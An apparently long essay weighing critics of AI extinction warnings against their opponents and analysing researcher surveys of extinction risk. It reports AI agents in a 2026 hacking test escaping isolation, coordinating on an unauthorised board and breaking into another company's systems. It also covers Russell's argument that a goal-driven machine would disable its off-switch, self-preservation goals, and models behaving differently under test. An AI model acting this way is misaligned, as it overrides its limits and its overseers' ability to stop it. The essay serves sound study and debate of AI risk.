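LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he is the only one of the three who thinks the alarm is misplaced. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* and reported on 1 October that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred only to recent cases in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, which he blamed on bad design and called "totally preventable".

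Yann LeCun also thinks the warning does harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears "extremely destructive", partly because he believes they are making some high-school students depressed.

### Who the critics are

LeCun is an expert on neural networks. In the late 1980s he developed convolutional networks, a design for recognising images that banks later used to read cheques, and from 2013 he ran Facebook's AI research laboratory. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, helped establish the statistical foundations of machine learning. He supervised Ng's doctorate, and Bengio, who supports the warning, worked under him as a young researcher. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, two of the academics who wrote a 2023 essay against the warning, belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that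 Bengio founded.

Some critics nevertheless make the charge of ignorance themselves. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper Libération, Jordan says that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. That description fits Coxon poorly, since he studied mathematics and spent about three years training large models. When Cerf asked about Hinton, Jordan could not make the same complaint. He objected instead that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, a standard that would also disqualify most of the critics in universities.

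Clément Delangue made a better version of the point. He runs Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, but still rejects the extinction warning. He wrote that asking Coxon about extinction is like asking the person who services your air conditioning about climate change. The Greek newspaper Ethnos (2026), summarising a CNN report, adds that Delangue did not call Coxon's opinion necessarily wrong or irrelevant, but wanted people to hear the whole range of expertise. His comparison is fair for step 4 of the argument, which is about conflict between machines and institutions, but it applies equally to LeCun, whose expertise, like Coxon's, is in the machines.

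### Language models as a dead end

LeCun's best-known technical argument is against step 1, the claim that AI may come to exceed people at most tasks. He accepts that machines will one day do so, but thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, will not. According to the NYU (2026) summary of his January interview with the New York Times, he expects the industry's concentration on these models to lead to a "dead end".

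LeCun's first premise is that text contains too little of what people know. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a large language model had trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, which gives 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. By this estimate, the child has taken in about fifty times as much data as the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. But bytes are a bad measure of knowledge. Most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before, and people blind from birth learn to reason well.

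A second premise is that language models accumulate errors because they write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000. The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but a model that checks its work, or an agent that runs its program and reads the error message, can repair a mistake.

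LeCun has since allowed a large exception. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, "except" in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). A month earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI could solve major open problems, though they complained about its effect on their subject. AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software development, so if machines are good at both, they can help to build successors that are better at other things.

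LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. That is a reasonable forecast about the speed of a technology that needs factories, electricity and experiments. But people can also lose control of a technology slowly, and the forecast gives little indication of how capable AI will eventually become.

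Instead of language models, LeCun wants to build "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave from video and other sensory data and predict the results of actions. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought such systems might take about a decade to mature. His new company, AMI Labs, exists to build them. So even if he is right about language models, his argument implies that step 1 would come through another design, perhaps in the mid-2030s. This counts against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, but much less against Bengio's figure, which had no fixed date.

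Jordan's objection is broader. According to him, Hinton thinks we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, then make any number of copies and combine what they learn until superintelligence results. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan told Cerf. But at least one step is routine, since developers already pool what many copies of a network learn. Jordan also gets Hinton's reason for worry nearly backwards. Hinton came to suspect that artificial networks learn in a different and better way than brains do. Jordan has better reason to doubt that pooled learning must lead to runaway growth, since nobody has shown that it must.

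### No drive to dominate

LeCun's other argument is against step 3 and does not depend on what language models can do. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people mistakenly connect intelligence with the wish to dominate because both occur in humans. Social primates evolved a drive for status and survival because those who had it left more descendants, but intelligence is a separate trait. In their view, nobody has to give a machine such a drive, and without it even a very intelligent machine would have no reason to take over.

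Russell replied in a long public exchange on Facebook that October that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it first disables anyone who might switch it off. This is the simplest form of instrumental convergence.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, p is the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and c is what the robot loses by disabling the switch. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables it, so it will disable the switch whenever c is smaller than p. If nobody has set a penalty for tampering, c is zero, and any chance of a shutdown is enough to make the robot disable the switch.

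LeCun did not dispute this, but replied that only somebody unbelievably stupid would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. In the example, he would make c very large. He has built the idea into his own designs, in which a machine plans its actions to reach a goal while satisfying fixed "guardrail" conditions, such as not hurting people.

This narrows the disagreement, because LeCun's argument now depends on engineers writing the right guardrails rather than on machines having no reason to resist people. A high penalty for touching the switch does not help if the robot can lock the door, mislead the person holding the remote control, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. The designer has to penalize every such route in advance, including the ones that a more intelligent planner will find first. This is the alignment problem again, and although it may be soluble, LeCun's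 point about evolution does not solve it. Russell's proof is also limited, because it applies to a machine that plans towards a fixed goal, which a chatbot answering a question may not be doing. It applies much better to an agent that works on a task for days.

Hinton makes the same point without the mathematics. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people, even if no human has bad intentions. Bengio adds a route that needs no planning. Language models learn by imitating text written by people, who want to stay alive, so a model may pick up something like self-preservation without anyone building it in. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he was still warning about machines with their own "preservation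 goals".

Bengio has also moved somewhat closer to LeCun's view of how far design can reduce the danger. Goldman (2026) reported that Bengio was more optimistic in January, by "a big margin", because of his research on systems that do not pursue goals. Bengio, Russell and LeCun each have a design that would in theory remove the danger, but none of them thinks the AI companies are building his design. LeCun is calm about this because he expects progress with the present models to stall.

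In Seoul, LeCun said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But jet engines became very safe after decades of accidents that killed some people and left others to learn from them, and a jet engine cannot recognise an inspection and behave differently during it. The claim about fine-tuning is also doubtful on present evidence, since Hubinger's team found that safety training failed to remove a planted behaviour from their largest models. Marcus agrees with LeCun about the limits of language models but disagrees with him here. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes Marcus as saying that "you can't really align them".

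### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave both sides something new to argue about when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

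In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured the test and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

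LeCun sees these events as failures of containment. He told Forlini that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan also saw bad engineering and said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that computer-security specialists also thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

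Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and now runs the AI company Cohere. He attributed the break-outs to "weak container security", according to 董, and saw no inner drive towards autonomy in the systems. But in the same interview he called the models the most powerful cyber weapons ever created. In his Cohere essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he writes that attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, and that AI needs guardrails.

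Gomez objects to the idea that the largest AI companies should write the rules. He compares them to the three credit-rating firms that American regulators singled out in 1975, which decades later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez has an interest in the outcome because he competes with the largest AI companies, but the history of the rating firms is accurate enough.

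LeCun and Gomez are right that the agents were attacking things because people had told them to, since the tests were about hacking, and that better containment would have kept them in. But weak containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they used the opening. No one at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke into another company's computers as a step towards doing well at their task. If that counts as "doing exactly what they've been asked", so does the behaviour of Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by obeying him. Gomez's remark that no drive to autonomy was involved does not answer Russell's argument either, because Russell's coffee robot has no such drive.

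The incidents are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI is only a tool, if a tool is something that takes no important action a person hasn't chosen. They also give step 3 some mild support, because the agents, without being asked by their users, sought information as a means to scoring well. They are not evidence that agents seek power in general or try to survive, and Anthropic's four cases involved no deceit. We also can't infer from them what would happen if agents met defenders who expected them. According to 董, Bengio wrote on 11 September that recent events had shown AI systems planning over days or weeks, and that the risk would become much worse if they got better at long-term strategy. This is an extrapolation, and whether readers accept it depends mostly on what they already thought of step 1.

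### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the most systematic case against the warning. Narayanan became known for showing that supposedly anonymous film ratings could identify the people who gave them. Kapoor, who was his doctoral student, had worked as an engineer at Facebook. Together they had found a basic statistical error affecting hundreds of scientific papers that used machine learning. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, will transform society over decades, and that people will stay in charge.

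Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating several things that people often call "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and institutions eventually reorganise themselves around them. The first stage can move very fast while the last remains slow. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to generative AI, which about 40% of American adults had used by August 2024, but which accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

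They argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the staff already knew. Hospitals become more careful after failures like this.

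Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that ordinary engineering offers many ways to control AI, including monitoring, circuit breakers, and limiting a program's access to what its task requires. The usual warning, by contrast, assumes that people will lose control unless they give a machine the right goals. They argue that a machine that pursued a goal as literally as Bostrom's paperclip maker would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, so they give little weight to estimates of its probability.

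This argument is stronger than LeCun's because it relies on institutions for safety rather than on flaws in the models, so it would still hold if language models turned out to be very capable. The July incident supports part of it, since limiting what the agents could access would probably have prevented the attack.

But the incident also shows the main gap in this argument, which is that slow diffusion through the economy protects nobody if the danger lies inside AI companies. The agents did their damage from inside the company that built them, before any of the slow stages of diffusion had begun. AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it.

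Some institutions are also less careful than the argument supposes. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus cites a report that the US Defense Department began using Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, within days of Grok producing antisemitic abuse that xAI struggled to stop. Using a model is very different from giving it command of anything, but few sectors seem to have more reason to wait.

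Another objection is that even if institutions give a system authority only after it has behaved well in smaller matters, they may still misjudge it. The rule works for employees and ordinary software, but it works less well for a system that can tell when it is being tested, as Coxon says the newest models can, because its record then shows only how it behaves under test. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem and that most of their defences do not rely on the system being honest. They may be right about systems roughly as capable as their overseers, but a good part of their argument rests on their doubt that AI will ever greatly exceed trained people with simple tools at tasks such as persuasion and geopolitical forecasting.

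In November 2025 they wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that the result would not be normal if strong AGI arrived and spread in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether and when that will happen.

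### Hype and present harms

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru object to the whole debate about extinction. Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru, a computer scientist, led a team on AI ethics at Google until 2020 and then founded an independent research institute. Her technical work includes *Gender Shades* (2018), in which she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women. Gebru complains that people ignore measured harms such as these in favour of imagined ones.

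Their argument has a premise about language models and another about attention. The first comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, which argues that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no connection to their meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. On this view, the extinction warning begins when people mistake fluent text for a sign of a mind and then fear it.

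Bender and Alexander Koller had defended the premise a year earlier with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. The deception works until the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say.

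Language models now answer questions of that kind quite sensibly. Whether they understand anything matters very little to how dangerous they are. Bender would say that they still understand nothing, and she may be right, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in whether or not they understood the word "password".

Some of these researchers argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI research, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that it focused on a fantasy and ignored the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Lajoie and Sridhar similarly argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that focusing on a rogue superintelligence may itself do harm. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, is concerned about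 a different present danger. NYU's *AGI's ETA* reports his fear of a society that hands so much of its thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio responded to the objection that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. He argued that nobody has to choose between the two, because laws that would hold companies responsible for discrimination and manipulation are similar to laws that would hold them responsible for catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, offers some experimental support. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried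 about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained the greater concern. The experiment tested only readers, however. Legislators have less time and funders have fixed budgets, so attention to catastrophe could still crowd out attention to present harms among them, where it matters most.

A reason to talk less about extinction is not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Critics of this school often move from one to the other by calling the warnings marketing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. This view is common on the left, but Josh Marshall, who is also critical of the industry, thought people adopted it too easily. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, published in Talking Points Memo, he wrote that left-leaning critics had responded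 to Coxon reflexively, with an answer that suited what they already believed.

The critics disagree about whether the warning helps the companies. Jordan told Cerf that it attracts attention and will give the companies an excuse when they disappoint their shareholders. LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They can't both be right about the motive, and a theory about why people make a claim is in any case poor evidence of whether the claim is true.

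### Intelligence misunderstood, or danger too distant

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has studied analogy and abstraction in machines since the 1980s. She argues that people who foresee superintelligence misunderstand intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she describes several errors that have made the field overconfident for decades. One is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another is to assume that intelligence is located entirely in the brain and can be separated from the body, emotion and culture, so that a machine could be given any amount of it.

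Mitchell argued against Russell in the New York Times in 2019. She finds the standard warning incoherent because it involves a machine intelligent enough to outwit all of humanity but foolish enough to misread a simple instruction. She argues that a system with truly general intelligence would have the common sense to know that a person who asks for paperclips does not want to be killed to make them.

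The objection works against some early versions of the warning, in which the machine seems to misunderstand, but not against Russell's. A system can know what people want and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster knows what his victim wants. Training decides which goals a system pursues, and Ngo and colleagues' example of the agent that kept collecting useless keys shows that training can go wrong even when the system is skilled. Mitchell's argument succeeds only if understanding human wishes brings with it a wish to satisfy them. Perhaps the two tend to come together in a machine that learned everything from people, but she hasn't shown that they must.

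In a 2025 column for Science, *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell explained apparent deception by chatbots without assuming that they intend anything. She argued that they play roles found in human writing and that people have rewarded them for pleasing answers. Her explanation is a useful correction to the more excitable press coverage, but it offers limited reassurance because step 2 of the warning relies on the same tendency of people to reward what looks good to them.

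Ng has changed his argument since he compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he wrote that he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and asked people who disagreed to talk to him. Hinton did, and the two men then announced that they agreed that AI scientists should work towards a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had, and that large AI models understand the world. Ng therefore disagrees with Bender about whether these models understand the world, although both reject the warning.

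Later that year, Ng gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. The model would not use the command. Ng took this as a sign that current safety methods work, and it was quite a good test of whether a chatbot will make the paperclip mistake. But it was a single conversation with a model that had nothing to gain from the command and little ability to act on its own. The agents of 2026, by contrast, took harmful steps that nobody had suggested.

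His main view is still that AGI is a long way off and that companies exaggerate how close it is. At the start of 2026 he proposed settling the matter with a test in which a judge would give an AI system several days of ordinary office work on a computer, with a browser and video calls, and see whether it did as well as a skilled professional. This proposal is much more useful than the Mars comparison because it specifies a result that would prove him wrong.

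Russell had already answered the argument that the danger is too distant to work on in *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, he argued, nobody would say it was too early to start work. He also wrote that AI development is less like worrying about crowded colonies on Mars than like preparing to move everyone there, at great expense, with no thought to what they would breathe. The asteroid comparison is slightly unfair, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and nobody knows what path AI will take. Ng's main point in 2015 was that he knew of no productive work to do on the problem. That was arguable then, but it is much harder to maintain now that researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and measure how well their colleagues find it.

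### Doubting the machines and still fearing them

Most of the critics so far doubt that AI will become very capable, or will do so soon, and conclude that it is not very dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, shares much of that doubt but rejects the conclusion. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and lead away from general intelligence. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he repeated that view, agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI, and said he shared Hinton's worry.

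His reason is that a system's power to do harm depends on what it can reach. Even a fool could destroy the world if he had the nuclear codes. In the short run, he worried about "mediocre AI", unreliable software with millions of users and access to email, money and other programs. On this view, an AI system's mistakes make it more dangerous once people have connected it to something important, whereas LeCun finds its limitations reassuring.

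Marcus judges the risk of extinction separately from how capable AI is. Until mid-2025 he thought literal extinction vanishingly unlikely, because people live everywhere, differ genetically and are resourceful. In July he raised his estimate to about 3%, though he was no more impressed by the technology and wrote that Grok was a long way from AGI. He raised it because his opinion of Musk had changed. Musk seemed unable to control his own model and fairly relaxed about the consequences, and he hoped to build billions of robots.

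After Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". The next day Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected extinction by 2030 outright. He allowed that superintelligence would presumably come one day, but he objected to the second half of step 4. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argued, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thought the people who warn of extinction imagine a war between humans and machines and know nothing about how wars work.

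Nobody has given a complete answer. Hinton mentions engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks, which could kill a great many people, but Marcus's points about geography and genetic variety apply to both. The better reply is that extinction need not involve a war. Most of the species that humans have wiped out were not their enemies. People cleared forests and drained marshes for their own purposes, and the animals that depended on those habitats died out over generations. Machines that controlled the planet's land and energy might do the same to people. But that would take a long time and could begin only after people had lost control, so it is a much stronger reason to worry about this century than about 2030.

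## Surveys that ask researchers how likely extinction is

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He cited a poll from that March, in which AAAI, the field's main scientific association, had sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honoured for long and important work. The question was when we would achieve superintelligence, which it defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

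Eighty fellows (41%) answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so on his reading 92.5% of respondents saw no threat.

Russell was one of the 54, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. That November, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had not asked about danger, and that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

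They were right about the poll, because Etzioni asked only about step 1 of the argument, whether and when AI will exceed people. Two fellows who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have given the same answer even if one thought it would be harmless and the other thought it would kill everyone. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not defend the inference that superintelligence is safe because it is far off.

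Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was not much better. They cited a 2012–13 poll in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the danger from human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad for humanity, either "on balance" or as an existential catastrophe. But only 29 of the 100 answered, and an outcome can be bad on balance without anybody dying.

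### Who gets the survey and what it asks

Dafoe and four co-authors also put the question about danger to a much larger group in 2016, in the first ESPAI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four rounds. The 2023 round is the largest with published results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported it in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025.

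The team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The earlier rounds had used only NeurIPS and ICML. The new list had about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Because publication determined who was listed, AI Impacts did not have to judge who counted as an expert, and researchers could not get onto the list by having strong opinions.

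The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named the team's affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk. The team offered $50 for completing the survey, which typically took 16 minutes. It had tested the payment on a small group and extended it to everyone after finding that people offered money answered much more often. It also sent at least four reminders. In total, 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

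The survey asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

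Near the end, a computer assigned each person one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and used the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the rest:

- About half the respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances" causing this outcome, at any time.
- About a quarter gave the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, also at any time.
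- The remaining quarter got the version about future AI advances with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

The three groups should hold similar opinions because they were assigned at random, so comparing their answers measures the effect of wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. Some critics saw that only 655 people answered the 100-year version and wrongly concluded that most respondents skipped the subject.

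### The answers in 2023

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

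The journal article at one point describes the last column as the share who gave *more* than 10%. That cannot be right for the question about control, because if 51% of the answers had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

A median of 5% means that when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the middle one is 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against reading it, as people often do, to mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. On the question about overall impact, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

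The median can be 5% while the mean is 16% because answers can't fall far below 5% but can rise far above it. If nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, with the two highest answers making up almost three-quarters of the total. ESPAI's answers are similarly lopsided. On the general question about AI advances, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, well above the mean.

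The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is the right figure for somebody who knows nothing about AI and decides to trust one respondent picked at random, because the chance of disaster from that person's point of view is the average of all the answers, including the high ones. Newspapers nearly always reported the 5%.

On the question about overall impact, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers in general are therefore less clearly split into frightened and dismissive camps than the famous ones are. The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, the figure Nanda called "ridiculously high".

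Respondents supported some steps of the extinction argument more than others. They put an even chance on machines outdoing people at every task by 2047. The median respondent also gave about even odds that AI would then speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, a version of Good's intelligence explosion. Of eleven traits that the survey said some leading AI systems might have in 2043, only "take actions to attain power", which belongs to step 3, had a median below an even chance.

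The 2023 survey took place in October, about six months after Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds, so it should have shown a shift if their reasons had persuaded much of the field. Like Hinton, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than before. The date by which they gave it an even chance moved from 2060 in the summer 2022 survey to 2047. But they did not, on average, become more afraid of it. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and their answers on extinction barely changed.

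Since 2016, researchers' estimates have changed mostly at the high end. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts reports that the share of respondents who gave such an outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

The team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Eleven per cent said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". So a majority of AI researchers agree with the critics that misunderstanding causes much of the worry, but a majority also give the worst outcomes a chance of 5% or more. These views are compatible if respondents were thinking of the public's fears and not their own, as Grace and colleagues suspect. In that case, their opinion of the public's fears is no reason to dismiss their own estimates.

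All these answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts also says on its page that they will be out "soon".

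The delay matters because the field has changed so much. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without help. By September 2026 Tao and his fellow medallists had accepted that AI could solve major open problems. Respondents whose forecast was so far off may well have revised their other answers.

### How much the wording matters

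AI could cause extinction in ways other than loss of control, such as people deliberately using it to build a weapon. Extinction through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But respondents who read the question about control gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general question. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 round had a gap in the same direction.

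Psychologists know this pattern well. People judge a specific story more likely than a general category because the story is easier to imagine, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group's probabilities cannot all be right.

A second discrepancy is between the same respondents' answers to different questions. On the question about overall impact, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and they gave a mean of 9% to a category that includes extinction. The extinction questions did not require this assumption, so respondents could have given lower answers to allow for the chance that such machines never come, but their answers were higher, between 14% and 19%. Some may have put permanent disempowerment in the milder "on balance bad" category, but the format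 is a likelier reason. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes notice that a higher probability of disaster leaves less for the other four, which is easy to miss when the question is only about the disaster.

Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is worded. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task was 2047, but when the team asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Asking for the year in which a given probability would be reached, rather than the probability by a given year, cut the wait for an even chance from 34 years to 17.

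Some researchers object to the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. He is right that the questions don't name one, which is the same gap in step 4 that Marcus complains about. But naming one might well raise the estimates, since the question about control comes closest to doing so and produced the highest answers.

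Dietterich, the former AAAI president who signed the cautious 2015 letter, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He thought almost any result on such questions could support an alarming conclusion. His criticism of the question about overall impact is fair, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions because they don't make that assumption.

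Grace answers the wider complaint by saying that the survey asked half the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. She also told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that there should be at least one survey to find out. Dietterich replied, in effect, that filling in a form is not a careful risk analysis, and that someone should fund one. Both are right, because Grace wants to know what researchers believe, which a sixteen-minute survey can measure, while Dietterich wants to know how likely extinction is, which takes far longer to work out.

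The survey's main weakness as evidence about extinction is that all three questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace freely admits this, and says she wanted to include any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. In January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey supports that claim only with "or something comparably bad" added.

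### Lightning and the 1-in-X format

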